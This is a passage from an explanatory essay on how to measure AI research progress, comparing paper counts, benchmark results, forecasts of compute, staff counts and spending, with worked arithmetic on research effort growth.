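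It is also unclear which papers to include. A method from computer vision may improve language models, but most vision papers don't. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that paper counts miss contributions from other fields and from academics to company research, while counts of company staff and compute leave out work done outside those companies. It concludes that experiments would settle more than further analysis of existing data.

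AI systems now also do some of the research. Suppose human effort grows by 20% a year for three years, and AI systems go from doing none of the research to doing a third of it. Human effort is then 1.73 times its starting level and total effort is 2.59 times its starting level, so total effort has grown by 37% a year. Publication data could omit this growth if the AI systems work inside companies, or exaggerate it because language models help people write more papers without doing more research.

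### Compute, benchmarks and staff counts

Paper counts have mostly followed gains in AI capability. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, after an influential paper in 2020. Individual papers can therefore come years before a breakthrough reaches the public, but the number of papers on a topic rises mainly after researchers have seen that it works. Conference review adds a further delay.

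Prieto's results also suggest that paper counts are a poor early indicator of AI progress. In the two years before ChatGPT, forecasters overestimated the number of papers and underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). For example, their median forecast for an object detection benchmark in January 2022 was 58.9, but the best system scored 63.3. Fewer papers than forecast did not mean that AI progress was slowing down.

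Benchmarks track progress better than papers do because they measure capability directly. But each benchmark stops being informative once systems approach the maximum score, so a long series has to combine many tests. Forecasters can also misjudge benchmark results. Prieto suspects that several of the worst forecasts were too close to the existing record when no new result had appeared for a while.

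Compute, like research effort, is an input to AI progress, and it matters whether or not a company publishes its methods. But outsiders have to estimate it when companies don't disclose it, and its growth is also hard to predict. The median forecast for the most compute used in any AI training run by February 2023 was 81% too high. Several other compute questions in the tournament were about the world's fastest supercomputers. Those machines mostly run scientific simulations, as Prieto notes, so the poor forecasts on those questions are weak evidence about AI.

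Staff counts measure research effort inside companies better than paper counts do, but they leave out compute and any research that AI systems do. Spending covers all three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats growth in research effort as growth in spending minus growth in the prices of researchers and compute. If a company's research budget doubles while those prices rise by 10%, its effort grows by about 82% (2/1.1 ≈ 1.82), regardless of how many papers it publishes.
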